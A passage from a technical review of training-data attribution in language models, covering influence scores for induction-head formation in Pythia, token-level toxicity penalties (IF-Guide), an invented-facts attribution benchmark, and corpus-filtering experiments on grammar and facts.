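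*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. The first, a previous-token head, adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" is marked as following "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. Induction heads form abruptly, early in training, in models of every size with more than one layer.

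Researchers detect induction heads with a prefix-matching score. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, so that it can predict the second half only by copying the first, and measure how much attention the head gives to the token it should copy. In the sequence "lamp seven fox lamp seven fox", the head should attend to the first "seven" when it reaches the second "lamp", and to the first "fox" when it reaches the second "seven". If it gives these tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its score is the average, 0.5. Chen and colleagues used random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens and averaged over 100 of them. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and that the highest score is 0.98.

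### Replacing the query with a probe

Chen and colleagues replace the query loss in the influence function with a probe, a number that measures how well the head does its job. They also ignore every parameter outside the head:

score(d) = −pᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ gₕ(d)

Here p is the gradient of the probe with respect to the head's parameters, gₕ(d) is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the same parameters, and Hₕ is their curvature, estimated with EK-FAC. The formula has a minus sign because the probe should rise, whereas a query loss should fall. A positive score means extra weight on the document should strengthen the head.

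For induction heads, the probe runs the model on repeated random sequences and measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of the token to be copied. This measurement depends on both where the head attends and what it outputs. For previous-token heads, which Chen and colleagues also studied, the probe measures average attention to the immediately preceding token.

Restricting the calculation to a head's parameters makes it much smaller. In the smallest model Chen and colleagues used, a head has about 16,000 of the 14 million parameters. But the restricted calculation leaves out indirect influence. An induction head needs a previous-token head, and the induction head's score doesn't count a document that helps only by forming the previous-token head. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the score as an estimate of direct influence.

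The method also requires a component whose function is already known. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) aims to extend it to behaviours such as sycophancy and harmful compliance, for which nobody knows the circuit in advance.

### Deleting and duplicating sequences

Chen and colleagues used four models from Pythia, an open family whose exact training data and order are public. They scored every training sequence from the period when the heads form. For induction heads, this is roughly when the prefix-matching score climbs from a noise level of about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. They then retrained the models with sequences either deleted or duplicated. To delete a sequence, they masked its gradient, so that it stayed in its batch but did not affect the parameters. To duplicate sequences, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step. They kept the random seed, settings and order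 of the other data the same. The table gives the design for induction heads.

| Model | Steps searched | Sequences scored | Deleted | Duplicated | Copies inserted at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 900 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 800 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 700 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 600 |

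The interventions therefore covered about 10% of the sequences, or 12% for duplication in the 160M model. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences, so 100,000 extra copies add about 98 steps. The control runs inserted or deleted the same number of random sequences, which separates the effect of the selected data from the effect of changing the amount of training.

Deleting the top-ranked sequences delayed or weakened the target head at all four model sizes, while deleting random ones had almost no effect. Duplicating the top-ranked sequences made the head form sooner than duplicating random ones did. Previous-token heads responded in the same way. Chen and colleagues also switched off the target head in the 14M model and measured how far the score of the correct token fell. This more direct measure of the head's contribution ranked the runs in the same order.

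The changes in prefix-matching scores were moderate. In the 14M model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1, and most heads shifted in the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while the scores of some others rose, so other heads may have taken over its function. In larger models, a single head's score may therefore not reliably show how well the whole model can copy.

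A stricter control tested whether the method merely finds repetition. The control data matched the selected data in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, in domain, and in entropy (how unpredictable the text is). The selected data still had the strongest effect. Selecting data with a probe that measured only the head's attention worked less well than using the full probe. The ranking therefore seems to capture more than a count of repeated phrases, though repetition is clearly a large part of it.

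### Files full of repetition

The top-ranked sequences for the 14M model include an XML file of colour settings that repeats long, nearly identical strings, a LaTeX question about topological spaces, PHP code, a database of Romanian university courses, and a text that consists of "Aczg" over and over. Such text gives the model many chances to learn the copying of repeated patterns that induction heads perform, and a quality filter might remove much of it.

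Induction heads in the model shared many of their top sequences with each other, but far fewer with heads of other kinds. When Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated the sequences selected for one induction head, the other induction heads changed too. This makes it unlikely that the method just picks out text with large gradients throughout the model.

For the larger OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues inspected the top sequences but did no retraining to test whether those sequences affected the induction heads. The sequences include alphabetical word lists, numbered television episodes, and a list of misspellings of "magnesium hydroxide chewable tablets". These examples suggest that larger models draw on a more abstract kind of repetition, in which a template recurs with different contents. That is plausible for the numbered episodes, but a few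 examples per model are weak evidence of a trend.

### Synthetic repetition

Chen and colleagues then tried to turn the ranking into a reusable method, much as Matlin and colleagues recommend. They gave the top 2,000 sequences from the 14M model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted around 900 templates and wrote a program to generate new text from each. They inserted the generated text into the training data of all four models and compared prefix-matching scores at the end of the training interval.

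| Model | Synthetic sequences | Baseline score | Score with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The score rose by about 0.05 in every model, or 10% to 16% of the baseline. For the 14M model, the extra sequences amount to 98 additional steps during a period of rapid change, which might explain part of the gain. The 160M model received only about ten steps' worth, so extra training is unlikely to explain its gain. Chen and colleagues checked general prediction loss and factual recall in three of the models and found that neither got noticeably worse.

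Templates derived from the 160M model's own top sequences raised its score only to 0.521. The small model's templates worked better, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the same structures drive induction heads at every scale. It could also mean that the ranking is noisier for the larger model, or that DeepSeek-V3 happened to write better templates the first time. The published comparison has no error bars to help decide between these explanations.

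In an experiment on the 14M model, synthetic text worked better than duplicated natural text up to 50,000 sequences but worse at 100,000, probably because the 900 templates provided too little variety at that scale. Natural text worked better when the copies were spread over 500 steps than when they were added all at once.

### A parallel change in in-context learning

When the interventions strengthened or weakened induction heads, a measure of in-context learning changed with them. This measure is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens, and it becomes more negative as the model makes better use of earlier text. Chen and colleagues call this result direct causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning, a hypothesis that Olsson and colleagues had supported mostly with correlations in larger models.

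The evidence is weaker than that for two reasons. First, the interventions change the data, which could affect the heads and the measure separately. Chen and colleagues concede that such confounders remain possible. Second, much of what the measure picks up is copying. Şahin and colleagues computed a similar measure for their model trained without the loss on copyable tokens. That model can still learn new tasks from examples, but its score on ordinary text got worse during training, while the ordinary model's improved suddenly. When they counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

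The Pythia result therefore shows that data that speed up the formation of copying heads also speed up the gains from copying. It provides little evidence about the broader ability that Han and colleagues tried to trace in OPT.

### The pace of formation and the final level

Models trained with the selected sequences deleted or duplicated eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores, so the selected data changed how soon the head formed much more than how strong it became. These results do not support Chen and colleagues' description of the deleted sequences as necessary for the head to develop. They conclude that its formation is a "collective property" of the training distribution. However, they followed the heads only through early training and do not analyse the 14M model beyond about step 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000, so the similar scores were measured soon after the heads formed,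 not at the end of pretraining.

This fits the distribution of influence, because the top 10% of sequences account for up to half of the total positive influence and deleting them leaves at least half in place. The influential sequences were also interchangeable. Chen and colleagues replaced those in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential sequences from earlier or later in training, and each replacement worked better than random data.

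The influential sequences were spread evenly over the whole period, even though the head formed abruptly. Chen and colleagues infer that the head forms by steady accumulation and is not triggered by any special batch. The even spread alone is weak evidence for this, because their algorithm scores all sequences at one set of parameters, and Pythia's data are shuffled, so any period should contain about the same mix. Lee and colleagues recomputed influence as training went on and found that it can peak sharply at such transitions. The two findings are compatible, since the same kind of text can be available throughout training but matter most at one stage.

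The most telling test masked a random 95% of the sequences while the induction head was forming. The head's score still rose substantially with training on only the remaining 5%, about 51 sequences per step. Most of the influential sequences must have been among those masked, so no particular set of them can have been essential.

Separate work helps to explain why such a drastic cut has so little effect. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared 35 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that the number of steps before induction heads start to form is roughly proportional to

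1 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences per step and C is their length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Cutting B to a twentieth multiplies the number of steps by 20^0.37, or about three, so a model trained that way from the start would form its heads later but after seeing only about 15% as many tokens.

Random masking leaves the proportion of repeated text unchanged, but changing that proportion can determine whether the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurred within a passage and how often the same token followed it again. When a tenth of the tokens were recurrences, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. In natural text, increasing the share of passages with repeated pairs made the heads develop faster once they had started, but didn't significantly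 change when they started. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no heads formed. Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025) likewise found in *The emergence of sparse attention* that repetition speeds up the formation of an induction head in a simplified recall task.

Intervening on individual tokens throughout the corpus also has much larger effects than deleting a tenth of the sequences. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the weight of tokens that follow the induction pattern in a model with 3 million parameters. More weight made the heads form sooner, and less weight delayed or prevented them. In the billion-parameter model of Şahin and colleagues, removing the loss on every copyable token, 31.7% of the total, left one head instead of 12 with a prefix-matching score above 0.8. After 5,000 steps, that model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the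 time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one trained without the loss on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

Deleting the highest-ranked sequences leaves plenty of repetition in the rest of the corpus, while these token-level interventions weaken it everywhere. A high influence score can therefore correctly identify a sequence that makes a head form sooner, even if the head would have formed without it. Testing whether a model would lack the ability altogether requires removing the pattern wherever it occurs.

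## Scoring tokens instead of whole documents: toxicity and invented facts

Researchers could weaken induction heads token by token because a simple rule identifies the tokens that teach a model to copy, but no such rule identifies those that teach it to be abusive or to state a particular fact. Gradient scores might find these tokens, but most of the searches described so far scored whole documents. A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so hundreds of unrelated tokens can obscure the effect of a few relevant ones. Two experiments, one on toxic language and one on invented facts, tested whether scoring each token separately finds the relevant ones.

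### Removing toxic documents

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, first tried scoring whole documents. They trained Pythia-160M from scratch on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a web corpus. The model's own output was too rarely toxic, and too uniform, to serve as a query, so they used the toxicity classifier Detoxify to select prompts with toxic continuations from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark. They averaged the gradients of these continuations, scored every training document with EK-FAC, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch.

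Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but perplexity got worse by 21% and accuracy on LAMBADA by 13%. There was no run with a random half removed, so some of this harm may come from training on less text.

The small effect could mean that the ranking was poor, or that the remaining documents still contained enough toxic text for the model to learn from. Poor ranking was probably at least partly responsible, because in a later experiment on the same model, replacing the documents that Detoxify flagged as toxic with clean text lowered the average toxicity score by 39% and slightly improved perplexity.

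### Subtracting ordinary text and scoring each token

Many top documents owed their high scores to punctuation and common words such as "the". Toxic continuations are also ordinary English, so their average gradient partly points towards better prediction of English in general. Coalson and colleagues removed this shared part by subtracting the average gradient of non-toxic continuations, and then gave every token t its own score:

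score(t) = (g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(t)

Here g_toxic and g_safe are the average loss gradients of the two groups of continuations, H is the curvature estimated with EK-FAC, and g(t) is the gradient of the loss on token t alone. A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A token's score concerns only the prediction of that token, so it does not estimate the effect of deleting the token from the text, which would also affect the predictions of later tokens.

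In a simple example that ignores the curvature, g_toxic is (3, 2) and g_safe is (3, 0). The first parameter helps with all English and the second only with insults. A common word with gradient (1, 0) scores 3 before the subtraction and 0 after it. An insult with gradient (0, 1) scores 2 both times, so the subtraction moves it above the common word.

Taking the highest-scoring tokens directly still did not work, so Coalson and colleagues also used the surrounding text:

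1. Mark every token whose score is in the top 1%.
2. Rank the documents by how many marked tokens they contain and by the sum of those tokens' scores. The two numbers are combined with a harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.
3. Go down this ranking, selecting each marked token and its neighbour on either side, until the selection reaches 20 million tokens, or 2% of the corpus.

They then trained a new model with a different loss:

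loss = −Σ log p(t) over the other tokens + λ Σ log p(t) over the selected tokens

With λ = 1, the gradient on a selected token is the negative of the usual one, so training lowers the token's probability instead of raising it. With λ = 0, the selected tokens don't contribute to the loss.

### Toxicity and general ability after the penalty

To test the models, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 short continuations for each of up to 10,000 new prompts and scored each one from 0 to 1 with Detoxify. They reported the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B. DPO fine-tunes a finished model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and RAD uses a second model to steer each word choice during generation.

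| Method | Average highest rating | Share of prompts | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.591 | 18.74 | 50.9 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 0.458 | 0.448 | 18.48 | 49.8 |
| Remove documents flagged by Detoxify | 0.375 | 0.357 | 18.58 | 49.1 |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.433 | 19.14 | 54.4 |
| RAD | 0.162 | 0.138 | – | 52.2 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.065 | 22.22 | 46.4 |

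Across four models with 160 million to about 1 billion parameters, IF-Guide cut the average highest toxicity rating by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 and the share of prompts that led to toxic text by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. The often-quoted four- to tenfold range therefore combines two measures.

The penalty also made the larger models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 4% for Pythia-160M, 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. Pythia-1B ended up with a higher perplexity than the untreated Pythia-410M (20.80), which has less than half as many parameters. Coalson and colleagues attribute the increase to the small training set and expect the method to do better with more data, but their budget didn't allow them to test that.

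Matlin and colleagues used Detoxify both to select the toxic queries and to score the results, which could exaggerate the method's effect. With a second classifier, built to recognise implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, both measures still fell on the same benchmark, but only by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8. These figures do not support the paper's claim that the reduction is 4 to 10 times for implicit toxicity too.

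### Ignoring the tokens or training against them

The most useful run for tracing toxicity to its sources is a control on Pythia-410M with λ = 0, which kept the selected tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The average highest rating fell from 0.57 to 0.30, compared with 0.14 under the full penalty. The share of prompts fell from 0.58 to 0.26, compared with 0.09. Perplexity did not change.

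Leaving out 2% of the tokens thus roughly halved toxicity with no measurable harm, while removing 10% of the documents had barely reduced it in the smaller model. This is good evidence that the token scores found text that affects toxicity. The largest reductions, however, depend on training the model against that text, which is a different intervention from leaving it out.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Coalson and colleagues averaged Pythia-1B's internal activations over toxic prompts and over non-toxic ones, and took the difference as a "toxicity direction". In the ordinary model, moving the activations along this direction made the output steadily more toxic. In the model trained with the penalty, the same change had no effect, but moving the activations in the opposite direction pushed both measures to 1.0. Coalson and colleagues interpret this as a learned direction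 that suppresses toxicity, which fits poorly with their description of the model as simply lacking toxic representations.

The penalty also works on a model that became toxic through training on other data. Coalson and colleagues used it to fine-tune Pythia-2.8B, which had been pretrained on the Pile. The two measures fell by factors of 3.0 to 4.9 and 3.9 to 8.3, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. This is a better trade-off than the one in pretraining, but fine-tuning cannot show which documents made Pythia-2.8B toxic.

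The results are sensitive to how many neighbours are included with each marked token. In tests on Pythia-410M, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 0.43 with no neighbours, 0.09 with one on either side and 0.45 with two. Coalson and colleagues suggest that using two includes too much harmless text. Raising the limit on selected tokens from 2% to 2.5% increased perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3, and setting λ above 1 made the models repeat tokens endlessly. Anyone applying the method to another corpus or behaviour would probably have to tune these settings again.

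### Choosing tokens with a classifier

Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B takes 145 hours on one high-end GPU. Pythia-160M takes 7.5 hours with some computational shortcuts, and the tokens it chose worked about as well for larger models, which agrees with the finding that small models can select useful data for larger ones. But every selection came from the same billion tokens. Matlin and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the method works on a new corpus, and whether it beats simple token classifiers once the compute for EK-FAC is included.

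The experiments do not include such a classifier as a baseline. The two filtering methods in the table remove whole documents, so IF-Guide's advantage over them could come from working with tokens, from the penalty, or from the influence scores.

Filtering tokens instead of whole documents helps even without influence scores. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving related knowledge of biology. They used a classifier to label medical text and trained 521-million-parameter models with 3% to 50% of all tokens filtered out. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text than document filtering. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering left the model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the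 compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

Running a classifier of this kind on toxic text, with the same 2% limit and the same penalty, would show how much the influence scores add. The scores may be worth the computation mainly for behaviours that people cannot easily label.

### Invented facts with known sources

For toxicity, nobody knows which tokens a perfect method would select. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on documents that state facts about things that do not exist. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Any correct answer must come from the documents that state the fact, so a good ranking should put those documents first.

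In the first task, each fact defines a function that always returns the same value. Both the function's name and its value are new tokens that the model has never seen. The documents are tutorials, reference pages, test files and so on, each about 140 words long. Queries such as "The output of f2(67) is" use a phrasing that appears in none of the documents.

A harder version adds one look-alike for every real document. Each look-alike is a single line in exactly the form of the query, with the right value but a different function, such as "The output of g2(31) is v2". It contains no evidence about f2.

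In the second task, the documents teach rules for sorting objects into two queues, called Cedar and Birch. One rule might send suitcases with a red strap to Birch and all other suitcases to Cedar. The query describes a "valise" with a new combination of properties, so the model has to apply the rule to an object that its training documents never mention.

### Repetition and look-alike documents

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with N documents, recall is the share of them ranked in the top N. With 50 facts, a random ranking would have a recall of 0.02 at every N, or 0.01 with look-alikes. The first five columns of figures below give recall for the functions without look-alikes, and the last gives the average over all values of N with look-alikes.

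| Ranking method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
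| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 partly because its gradients are compressed so heavily. With about 32 times as many numbers per gradient, recall falls only to 0.51. This fits with *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, which argues on theoretical grounds that too small a projection can hide influential examples. TrackStar's low scores may also understate how well the method works, because Yu and colleagues had to run it without the optimiser's statistics and left the query gradients out of its curvature correction.

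The number of training passes also changes along the table, because Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps. The model went through each document 200 times when N was 1 but only four times when N was 50, which may explain some of the decline. They also report that the number of facts matters less than the number of documents per fact, but EK-FAC is an exception. With ten documents per fact, its recall fell from 0.67 for 50 facts to 0.22 for 100.

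Document length also contributes to the collapse with look-alikes. Yu and colleagues averaged the score over a document's tokens, which dilutes the relevant tokens much more in a real document of about 250 tokens than in a look-alike of about 12. When they summed the token scores instead, EK-FAC's recall with look-alikes rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

Keyword search (BM25) beat every gradient method in the table. The function's name is a unique token that appears in both the query and the right documents, which makes the task very easy for BM25. BM25 also scored perfectly on the sorting rules, whose documents share their property words with the query. The benchmark shows how gradient methods fail, but it gives no reason to use them for this kind of search.

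### How confident predictions lose their weight

Much of the failure follows from the loss function. The ordinary loss on a token with probability p is −log p, and its slope with respect to p is −1/p. The log-odds loss is −log(p / (1 − p)), and its slope is −1/(p(1 − p)). The first slope is 1 − p times the second. By the chain rule, the same holds for the slope along every parameter of the model:

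gradient of the ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The log-probability gradient is half as long as the log-odds gradient for a token with p = 0.5, and 1% as long for a token with p = 0.99. This is the saturation problem again, but the simple remedy here is to use the log-odds gradient for the training documents. Its length, measured at the model's output scores, stays between 1 and √2 even as p approaches 1.

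A made-up document shows how the weighting and the dilution combine. Suppose ten tokens state the fact, each with p = 0.99 and a log-odds score of 1. The other 230 tokens are irrelevant, with p = 0.5 and log-odds scores that vary around zero, typically by 0.1. Under the ordinary loss, the relevant tokens contribute 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while the irrelevant ones typically add up to about √230 × 0.05 = 0.76 in either direction. Under the log-odds loss, the relevant tokens contribute 10 and the irrelevant ones about 1.5.

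Yu and colleagues' second remedy is to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. In the example, this would exclude nearly all the noise under the log-odds loss. It would help little under the ordinary loss, because the relevant tokens score only 0.01 each and many irrelevant ones score higher.

The log-odds gradient comes from TRAK, in which Park and colleagues also multiplied each document's score by 1 minus its average probability. Yu and colleagues noticed that TRAK's top results improved when they dropped this factor. The factor does great harm when there are look-alikes. It was about 0.008 for the real documents, which the model had memorised, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the look-alikes, so the look-alikes got more than 20 times the weight.

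Chang and colleagues had also tried log-odds gradients in TrackStar, and the reciprocal rank barely changed (0.293, against 0.295 with the ordinary loss). But they multiplied each token's gradient by 1 − p, which turns it back into the ordinary gradient, so they did not test log-odds gradients without that factor.

### Recall with both remedies

In one model with 50 documents per fact and look-alikes, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Averaging the ten highest token scores alone raised recall to 0.30, switching to the log-odds loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The table shows averages over different numbers of documents and training runs.

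| Task and method | Ordinary loss, all tokens | Ordinary loss, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions: dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions: EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions: TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| With look-alikes: dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With look-alikes: EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
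| With look-alikes: TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Sorting rules: dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules: EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Sorting rules: TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Without look-alikes, the log-odds loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With them, the dot product needs both the log-odds loss and the selection of the top ten tokens, partly because that selection also removes the advantage of short documents. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds scores of all tokens instead of averaging them, the dot product reached 0.85 and EK-FAC 0.99. TrackStar hardly improves when look-alikes are present. Yu and colleagues suspect that its scaling to unit length favours short documents in a way that choosing the top tokens cannot undo.

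The sorting rules remain difficult, possibly because they lack a shortcut that makes the functions easy. Each function has its own value, so finding the documents that contain that value is enough to find the right ones. Under the log-odds loss, the value's token was 5 to 11 times as common among the ten highest-scoring tokens as in the documents overall. The look-alikes also contain the value, but only once, while a typical real document repeats it several times, which could be enough to tell them apart. The sorting rules all share the answers Cedar and Birch, so the answer doesn't identify the rule. A stricter test would use look-alikes that are as long as the real documents and repeat the value as often.

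The setting is also very different from ordinary pretraining. The model trained at least four times on each of a few hundred or thousand artificial documents, which makes very confident predictions common. Fine-tuning cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the three models that Yu and colleagues checked. Sindlinger and colleagues, discussed below, test influence scores on models they pretrained from scratch.

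### Removing the top documents and training again

The documents that state a fact are not always the ones the model depends on, so Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on real facts, similar to Park and colleagues' test. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, and picked 50 facts it had learned. They then used each method to select 11,522 examples to remove, the same number as were marked as stating any of the 50 facts. They fine-tuned the model again without those examples, using up to eight random seeds.

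The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from runs where nothing was removed. The last two columns describe the log-odds versions where these exist. "Related facts" are other facts of the same kinds, such as other people's birthplaces.

| Examples removed | Fall, original score | Fall, log-odds | Share of marked examples removed | Fall on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 8 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
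| EK-FAC's choices | 30 | 44 | 27% | 15.3 |
| Dot product's choices | 7 | 22 | 17% | 8.4 |
| BM25's choices | 15 | – | 76% | 2.4 |
| All examples marked as stating the facts | 9 | – | 100% | 1.1 |

Log-odds gradients improved all three methods, and TRAK's effect grew almost fivefold. Keeping only the ten highest token scores made little further difference. The fall grew from 44 to 46 points for EK-FAC and from 22 to 23 for the dot product. Dilution is probably less of a problem here because each example is a single sentence.

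Log-odds gradients plausibly help predict the effect of removing a sentence from the training data, because removing a well-learned sentence also undoes the effect it had before the model learned it. Restoring the weight of confident tokens partly accounts for that earlier effect. The correction is rough, since the gradient's direction still comes from the finished model.

BM25 found three quarters of the marked examples, yet removing the examples it chose lowered accuracy less than removing those chosen by any log-odds method. Removing every marked example lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Park and colleagues had reported the same pattern, but they measured the fall from the original model's perfect score on the chosen facts. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, retraining with nothing removed lowered accuracy to 86%, so retraining alone may explain part of the 12% fall that Park and colleagues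 found after removing the marked texts.

The log-odds methods also damaged the related facts, by 8 to 15 points, while facts of other kinds changed by at most 4. Yu and colleagues explain that some of the top-ranked examples teach the usual pattern of answers for a kind of question. The fall on the 50 chosen facts is still about three times as large as the fall on related facts, so most of the effect is specific to the chosen facts. But removing these examples to make a model forget one person's birthplace would also make it worse at giving other people's birthplaces.

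## Retraining without a grammatical pattern or a fact

Yu and colleagues used influence scores to choose documents, then removed them and measured what the model lost. Sindlinger and colleagues first removed every sentence with a chosen property, pretrained a second model on the rest, and compared the two models to establish what the first had learned from those sentences. They then checked whether influence scores find the same sentences. The searches of OPT's and Command R's pretraining data had no such reference point, so it was hard to tell whether an odd-looking top document was a mistake.

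### Splitting the corpus by a property

The experiment has three steps:

1. Split the corpus into sentences that have the property and sentences that do not.
2. Train one model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Score the training sentences for those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

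Four of the properties are grammatical patterns:

- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Existential "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Question words that have to stay with their noun, which the paper calls wh-island effects: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

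A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher total log-probability than the wrong one.

The other properties are facts from BEAR, a multiple-choice benchmark of 7,731 facts. Each question has about 32 candidate answers on average. BEAR puts each candidate into a sentence, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and counts the sentence with the highest probability as the model's answer. Sindlinger and colleagues credited a model with a fact only if it answered correctly with all three of BEAR's wordings. They tested only facts whose two names appear together in at least ten sentences of the corpus.

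To remove the facts the first model had learned, they deleted every sentence containing both names. They also deleted sentences containing only one of the names if that name occurred fewer than 30,000 times. Without this limit, they would have deleted every mention of France or Europe, which would have changed the corpus as a whole.

The models have the GPT-2 architecture, with 125 million parameters for the smaller corpora and 356 million for the larger ones. Each was trained for a single pass on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. That corpus supports only 601 of the facts, so Sindlinger and colleagues also trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which supports 3,221.

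### Accuracy lost by filtering

The table shows the results for the 5.6-billion-token corpus and for Wikipedia. The last two columns count the questions that only one of the two models got right.

| Property | Questions | Full corpus (%) | Filtered corpus (%) | Only full model right | Only filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 103 |
| Negative polarity items | 100 | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 1 |
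| Existential "there" | 1,000 | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 1 |
| Question words | 1,000 | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5 | 17.3 | 261 | 158 |

Filtering lowered accuracy by 32 points for negative polarity items but by only 3 to 4 points for facts. The model retrained on the filtered data still learned 398 of the 659 facts that the Wikipedia model had learned.

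The large losses are less informative than they look. For reflexives, the filter deletes every sentence that contains "himself" or "herself", so the second model is trained on almost no examples of either word and can only guess between them. This shows that a model needs examples of these words to use them, but not where it learned that "boy" takes masculine pronouns.

The drop in score on negative polarity items depends heavily on how one compares the sentences. Total log-probability favours shorter sentences, and the word "not" makes the correct sentence longer. When Sindlinger and colleagues divided log-probability by sentence length, the full model scored 99% and the filtered one 91%, a drop of 8 points rather than the 32 found with total log-probability.

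The filter for existential "there" has the opposite problem. In a hand-checked sample of 100, it caught 78% of the relevant sentences, and the ones it missed leave plenty for a model to learn from. The filter for question words caught only 62%, and 38% of the sentences it flagged did not have the pattern.

The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 facts but also gained 158 (last column), which raises a question about the third step. Sindlinger and colleagues think that filtering removes rival answers. For example, once the sentences about Warsaw are gone, the model can correctly give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, and the two models saw their data in different orders, so some answers would have changed even without filtering. If these chance changes are equally common in both directions, they could account for up to 158 of the 261 lost facts,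 which the researchers count as learned from the deleted sentences. Training a second model on the full corpus in a new order would show how many answers change without filtering.

### The contrast score

Like Coalson and colleagues, who subtracted the gradient of non-toxic text, Sindlinger and colleagues cancelled out what the two sentences in each pair have in common. They ranked each training sentence d by a contrast score:

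contrast(d) = influence of d on the correct sentence − influence of d on the wrong one

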